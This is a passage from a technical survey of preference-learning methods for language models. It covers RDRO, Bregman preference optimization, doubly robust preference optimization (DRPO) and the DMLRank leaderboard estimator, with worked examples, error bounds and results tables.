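| Learned with the original DDRO loss | 65% | 65% |
| Learned with the RDRO loss | 58% | 93% |

These figures assume unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, so more labels wouldn't remove the errors. The original DDRO loss leads to the same policy on both prompts because only the 30-point difference in approval matters here. RDRO comes closer to p₊ but overshoots it on the hard prompt. Both methods assume that preferred and non-preferred responses have the same mix of prompts, but in this example 80% of the preferred responses are to easy prompts.

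Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that α, the share of preferred responses, can vary in their datasets. RDRO beat DDRO on UF-G at every value of α they tried and performed comparably on MIX-14K. This suggests that the choice of α isn't critical, but they didn't test whether separate values for different prompts would work better. They propose estimating α for each prompt with a small additional model.

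A developer could also use the RDRO loss as it is before the mixture assumption is applied. That version needs only samples from the reference policy, which the developer can generate without annotators, and preferred responses. It still assumes that the preferred responses represent p₊ for each prompt, and it would ignore the information in the non-preferred labels.

### Ratio matching with DPO's target

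Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, also use Bregman divergences, but their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), requires pairs and keeps DPO's target. It matches the odds of a preference instead of the ratio between p₊ and p₋. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the two ratios are

R_data = P(y_l ≻ y_w | x) / P(y_w ≻ y_l | x)

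R_π = ( π(y_l|x) π_ref(y_w|x) / ( π(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x) ) )^β

If 73% of annotators prefer y_w, R_data is 0.37. R_π is the exponential of minus the implicit reward gap, so it equals 0.37 when that gap is 1, just as in DPO. Writing h for the convex function in the divergence, the BPO loss is

E[ h′(R_π) R_π − h(R_π) − h′(1/R_π) ]

The logistic choice of h gives the DPO loss. Other choices have the same optimal policy if the network is flexible enough, but they weight the examples differently during training. For example, with h(R) = (R − 1)², the gradient with respect to the implicit gap is about 27 times as large for a pair with a gap of 2 in the wrong direction as for a pair with no gap, compared with 1.8 times under DPO. Kim and colleagues therefore add a scaled version that controls the size of the gradients. They report that it improved the win rate and the diversity of responses over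 DPO, and that BPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 55.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The proof that every h leads to the same policy assumes that some policy matches all the preference odds at once, which is the Bradley-Terry condition. When that condition fails, different choices of h can lead to different policies.

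## Estimators that tolerate one wrong model

A developer who distrusts the Bradley-Terry formula can train a more flexible preference model, but that model may be wrong too. Doubly robust methods combine a preference model with the probabilities that the reference policy assigns to the recorded responses. The resulting estimate converges to the right value if either input is correct, and the developer doesn't need to know which one.

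Statisticians developed doubly robust estimation for missing data and causal inference. Suppose doctors gave a new drug mostly to sicker patients, and a researcher wants to know how all patients would have fared on it. The researcher could predict each patient's outcome with a model, or give more weight to treated patients who had been unlikely to get the drug. A doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) traces the idea to work by Robins and colleagues in 1994 and applies it to language models, using data in which each text has its own numerical outcome. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends it to comparisons between two responses.

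### Correcting a wrong prediction

Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often, and 73% of annotators prefer A. A new policy produces A 90% of the time, and a developer wants to know how often it would beat the reference policy. If a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, A wins 61.5% of its comparisons with the reference policy and B wins 38.5%. The new policy's win rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.615 + 0.1 × 0.385, or 59.2%.

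Now suppose the preference model wrongly predicts that only 40% prefer A to B. Using this model alone, the developer would calculate a win rate of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 46.0%, and conclude that the new policy is worse than the old one.

The labels can correct this error. In 1,000 comparisons of responses drawn independently from the reference policy, about 500 pair A with B. Annotators choose A in 365 of these, 165 more than the model predicts. Each response's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by that under the reference policy, or 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each extra win for A adds half the difference between these weights, 0.8, to the total correction. Averaged over all comparisons, the correction is 165 × 0.8/1,000, or 13.2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 46.0% to the correct 59.2%.

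Half the average weight of the chosen responses gives another estimate, which doesn't need a preference model. The table shows all three estimates with unlimited data when the developer has the wrong preference model, the wrong reference policy or both.

| Predicted preference for A (true value 73%) | Assumed reference probability of A (true value 50%) | Preference model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
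|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 50% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 46.0% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| 73% | 75% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 59.2% |
| 40% | 75% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 52.6% |
| 40% | 25% | 46.0% | 113.3% | 74.6% |

When both inputs are wrong, the correction can help or hurt. In the fourth row, it removes half of the preference model's error. In the last row, it overshoots, and the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than the estimate from the preference model alone.

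### The three estimators in DRPO

Xu and colleagues' doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximize its win rate over the reference policy, minus a KL penalty. IPO has the same objective when the reference policy generates the data.

For each prompt, let y₁ and y₂ be the two recorded responses, with z = 1 if the annotator chose y₁ and z = 0 otherwise. Write P̂ for the preference model, π̂_ref for the assumed reference policy and w(y) for the weight π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x). The direct estimator uses only the preference model:

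½ E[ P̂(y ≻ y₁) + P̂(y ≻ y₂) ],  with y drawn from π

The importance-weighted estimator uses only the weights and labels:

½ E[ w(y₁) z + w(y₂) (1 − z) ]

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction to the direct one:

direct estimate + ½ E[ ( w(y₁) − w(y₂) ) ( z − P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) ) ]

If the preference model is right, z − P̂ averages to zero for every pair, so wrong weights add no bias. If the weights are right, multiplying by w(y₁) and averaging over the reference policy's responses gives the same result as drawing y₁ from the new policy. The correction then equals the average gap between the true and predicted preference probabilities, which is the direct estimator's error. This step requires the model's two predictions for a pair, P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) and P̂(y₂ ≻ y₁), to sum to 1.

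The estimate P̂ can come from a Bradley-Terry reward model or from a model that allows cyclic preferences, such as the General Preference Model (GPM). Xu and colleagues call the two versions DRPO-BT and DRPO-GPM. If the reference policy is correct, DRPO-BT can estimate win rates correctly even when annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A developer knows the distribution of the responses if the reference policy generated both of them. When the responses come from other models or from a mixture of models, the developer has to estimate that distribution, usually by fine-tuning a model on the responses. Small errors in the estimate compound over a long response. If the estimated probability of every token is 1% too high, the estimated probability of a 100-token response is 2.7 times the true value.

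### How the two errors combine

Let a be the root-mean-square error of the preference model, and let b be that of the ratio π̂_ref/π_ref, which should equal 1. Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated win rate is, apart from constants,

V/n + (a + b)/n + a²b²

where n is the number of comparisons and V/n is the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. The first two terms vanish as data accumulate. The last one remains unless a or b is zero, but it is small when both inputs are roughly right. If a and b are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so the bias is of order 1 percentage point, whereas the direct estimator's can be of order 10. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the estimator eventually becomes as accurate as the theory allows.

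The product also appears in the bounds on the trained policy. The table leaves out constants, and its last three rows require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, e is the error of the fitted reward, and c is a positive constant.

| Method | Upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|
| DRPO, any preferences (shortfall in win rate) | β + √(v/n) + v/n + ab |
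| DRPO (shortfall in reward) | β + √(v/n) + v/n + eb |
| PPO (shortfall in reward) | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e |
| DPO (shortfall in reward) | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + b |

The b term in DPO's bound can overstate the harm from a wrong reference policy. If the policy can express any distribution, DPO with unlimited data learns the true reward gaps even if the reference policy in its loss is wrong. With a small β, the trained policy then almost always produces the best response, unless the assumed reference policy gives that response zero probability. A wrong reference policy therefore harms DPO mainly when the policy class is limited.

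The constants in DRPO's bounds grow with the largest weight that any policy in the class can give a response. A policy that always produces the same response, one with a reference probability of 10^(−10), gives it a weight of 10^10, so the bounds are loose for long responses unless the policy stays close to the reference.

### Training with limited weights

For training, Xu and colleagues include every comparison in both orders and minimize

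L_DRPO = −½ E[ P̂(y ≻ y₂) log π(y|x) + w̄(y₁) ( z − P̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) ) log π(y₁|x) ] + β · KL estimate

where y is a fresh response from the current policy and w̄ is the weight, limited to the range from 0.04 to 2.5. The first term makes a fresh response more likely in proportion to its predicted chance of beating a recorded one. The second uses the human label. If the model gives y₁ a 73% chance of winning, the factor z − P̂ is 0.27 when y₁ wins and −0.73 when it loses, so surprising labels have more influence.

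DRPO therefore needs a preference model and new responses throughout training, as PPO does. The experiments used two or three new responses per prompt and β = 0.04.

Without a limit on the weights, a few comparisons could dominate the gradient. The loss treats w̄ as a constant during differentiation, so a response whose weight exceeds the limit still affects training, but its effect is bounded. As with DDRO, long responses reach the limit easily, because small changes in each token's probability are multiplied together.

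Limiting the weights weakens the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy produces A only 10% of the time and the new policy produces it 99% of the time, with the same annotators and wrong preference model as before. The true win rate is 70.5%, and the preference model alone gives 41.1%. The correct weight for A is 9.9. If the estimate uses the limits from training, this weight falls to 2.5 and the corrected win rate is only 48.4%, even though the developer knows the reference policy exactly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that high variance can still be a problem when the two policies differ substantially.

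### Corrupting each input on purpose

Xu and colleagues tested the win-rate estimator on movie reviews from IMDb, where they could control both inputs. A language model continued the first five words of each review, a sentiment classifier supplied rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted those rewards into simulated preferences. They estimated how often a DPO-trained policy would beat the supervised model it started from. With the small language model GPT-Neo 125M, the true win rate was 68.1%.

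The wrong preference model was a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning on reviews. Over 500 simulations, the estimator with both inputs wrong had a much larger error than the others and barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives each estimator's root mean squared error, in percentage points.

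| Inputs | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Wrong preference model | 15.8 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Wrong reference policy | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Both wrong | 51.5 | 26.3 | 20.8 | 21.4 |

One correct input helps, but with the wrong preference model the error levels off at about 13 points. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in this test, which leaves some bias even when the reference policy is correct. An error that large would make it impossible to tell most competing policies apart.

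### Summaries and dialogue

For summarization, Xu and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit TL;DR summaries. The reference policy was a supervised model trained on a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities didn't match the distribution of the compared summaries. GPT-4o-mini judged the results, with instructions to favor the shorter summary if it kept the main idea. Both versions of DRPO did substantially better than PPO and DPO. The table shows how often DRPO-BT beat seven other methods.

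| Opponent | DRPO-BT's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

Training details probably explain DRPO's lead over DPO and its variants better than the wrong reference policy, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a cause. DPO and most of its variants ran with default settings and learned from fixed responses, whereas DRPO generated new ones throughout training. ORPO and CPO both leave the reference policy out of their losses, yet one nearly matched DRPO and the other lost to it nine times out of ten. IPO lost to DRPO almost every time, which is hard to attribute to its objective because both methods aim for the same win rate.

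The dialogue experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. DRPO-GPM did best on the dataset's held-out prompts. DRPO-BT was about as good as DPO and beat PPO 57% of the time. On AlpacaEval, where responses were compared with the supervised model's, DRPO-GPM did about as well as cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, which allow for mislabeled pairs, and better than the other baselines.

The 57% result is the most informative because DRPO-BT and PPO used the same reward model and both generated fresh responses. But the gain may not come from DRPO's correction term. It may instead come from maximizing a win rate, which can't exceed 1. PPO maximizes a reward with no upper limit, and in these experiments it tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens. Training DRPO without the correction term would distinguish between these explanations.

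Neither dataset clearly meets the condition that one of the two inputs is correct. For the summaries, the reference policy is wrong, so the guarantee requires a correct preference model, and human choices may not follow Bradley-Terry. For the dialogue data, Xu and colleagues had to estimate the reference policy by fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses. They chose this dataset because earlier work suggests its labels contain noise that Bradley-Terry doesn't describe. The results therefore show how DRPO performs when both inputs are probably somewhat wrong. The models are also small, which the researchers attribute to limited hardware.

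### Ranking language models without Bradley-Terry

The same correction can improve leaderboards based on people's votes, such as Chatbot Arena. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define a model's score directly from the preference probabilities, so the score keeps its meaning when no Bradley-Terry reward fits. If q(x) is the table of preference probabilities between models for prompt x, the scores are

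θ = E F( q(x) )

where the average is over prompts and F is a formula that the developer chooses. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average win rate against the others. Another is the Bradley-Terry projection, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds. A third, rank centrality, imagines a rater who keeps switching between models and is more likely to switch to one that beats the current model. A model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it in the long run.

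The choice can change which language model wins. Suppose three models, A, B and C, form the earlier cycle on every prompt, with 90% of people preferring A to B, 60% preferring B to C and 70% preferring C to A.

| | Borda score | Bradley-Terry projection | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

A wins under the first two definitions, but C wins under rank centrality because it beats A, where the rater often goes from B.

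To estimate the scores, Frauen and colleagues train a classifier to predict votes and add a correction for its errors:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [ F( q̂(x_i) ) + Σ_{j≠k} ( s_jk / ê_jk(x_i) ) J_jk ( vote_jk − q̂_jk(x_i) ) ]

Here s_jk is 1 if someone compared models j and k on prompt i and 0 otherwise, ê_jk is the estimated probability of that comparison, and J_jk is the slope of F, or how much the scores change with that preference probability. If a pair has a 5% chance of being compared, each of its votes counts 20 times, which compensates when a site compares some models more often than others.

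For Borda scores, which are averages of the preference probabilities, the estimate is doubly robust in the same sense as DRPO's. The other two scores are nonlinear in these probabilities, so their error bound also includes the squared error of the predicted votes, and the classifier must be reasonably accurate. Suppose 73% of voters prefer one of two models, a log-odds gap of 0.99. If the classifier predicts 40%, the corrected Bradley-Terry gap is 0.97. If it predicts 10%, the corrected gap is 4.80, even with unlimited votes and exact comparison probabilities.

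The method, DMLRank, also provides confidence intervals. It splits the data into parts and makes predictions for each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that overfitting doesn't make the intervals too narrow. In 100 simulations with 1,000 prompts each, Frauen and colleagues compared it with a plug-in estimator that uses the same classifier without the correction. Coverage is how often the 95% intervals contained the true scores.

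| Score | Error, plug-in | Error, corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

With 2,000 prompts, the intervals for the corrected Bradley-Terry projection had only 85% coverage, so they can be somewhat too narrow. In another simulation, when preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, the most accurate estimator was one that assumed it. The corrected projection did better than that estimator when the researchers added preference cycles.

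A developer can also give the classifier an AI judge's predictions as an input. More accurate judges reduced the error in simulations, and the correction keeps a judge's bias from carrying over directly to the scores. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule for choosing which pairs to label on a limited budget, favoring pairs that people disagree on and that strongly affect the scores. This rule lowered the average error by 4% to 15% compared with random selection, but the confidence intervals overlap.

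On Chatbot Arena data with 32,980 prompts and 20 models, the rankings largely agreed with the published one, though the Bradley-Terry projection differed from it more than the other two scores did. The plug-in intervals had almost no width, while the corrected ones were visibly wider. The true ranking is unknown, so neither set of intervals can be checked against it.

The method needs every pair of models to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, and rare pairs can make the weights unstable, as in DRPO. It also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote exists doesn't depend on which answer the person prefers. If users mostly vote when a particular model gives a bad answer, the recorded votes will understate that model's quality, and the correction can't remove this bias.
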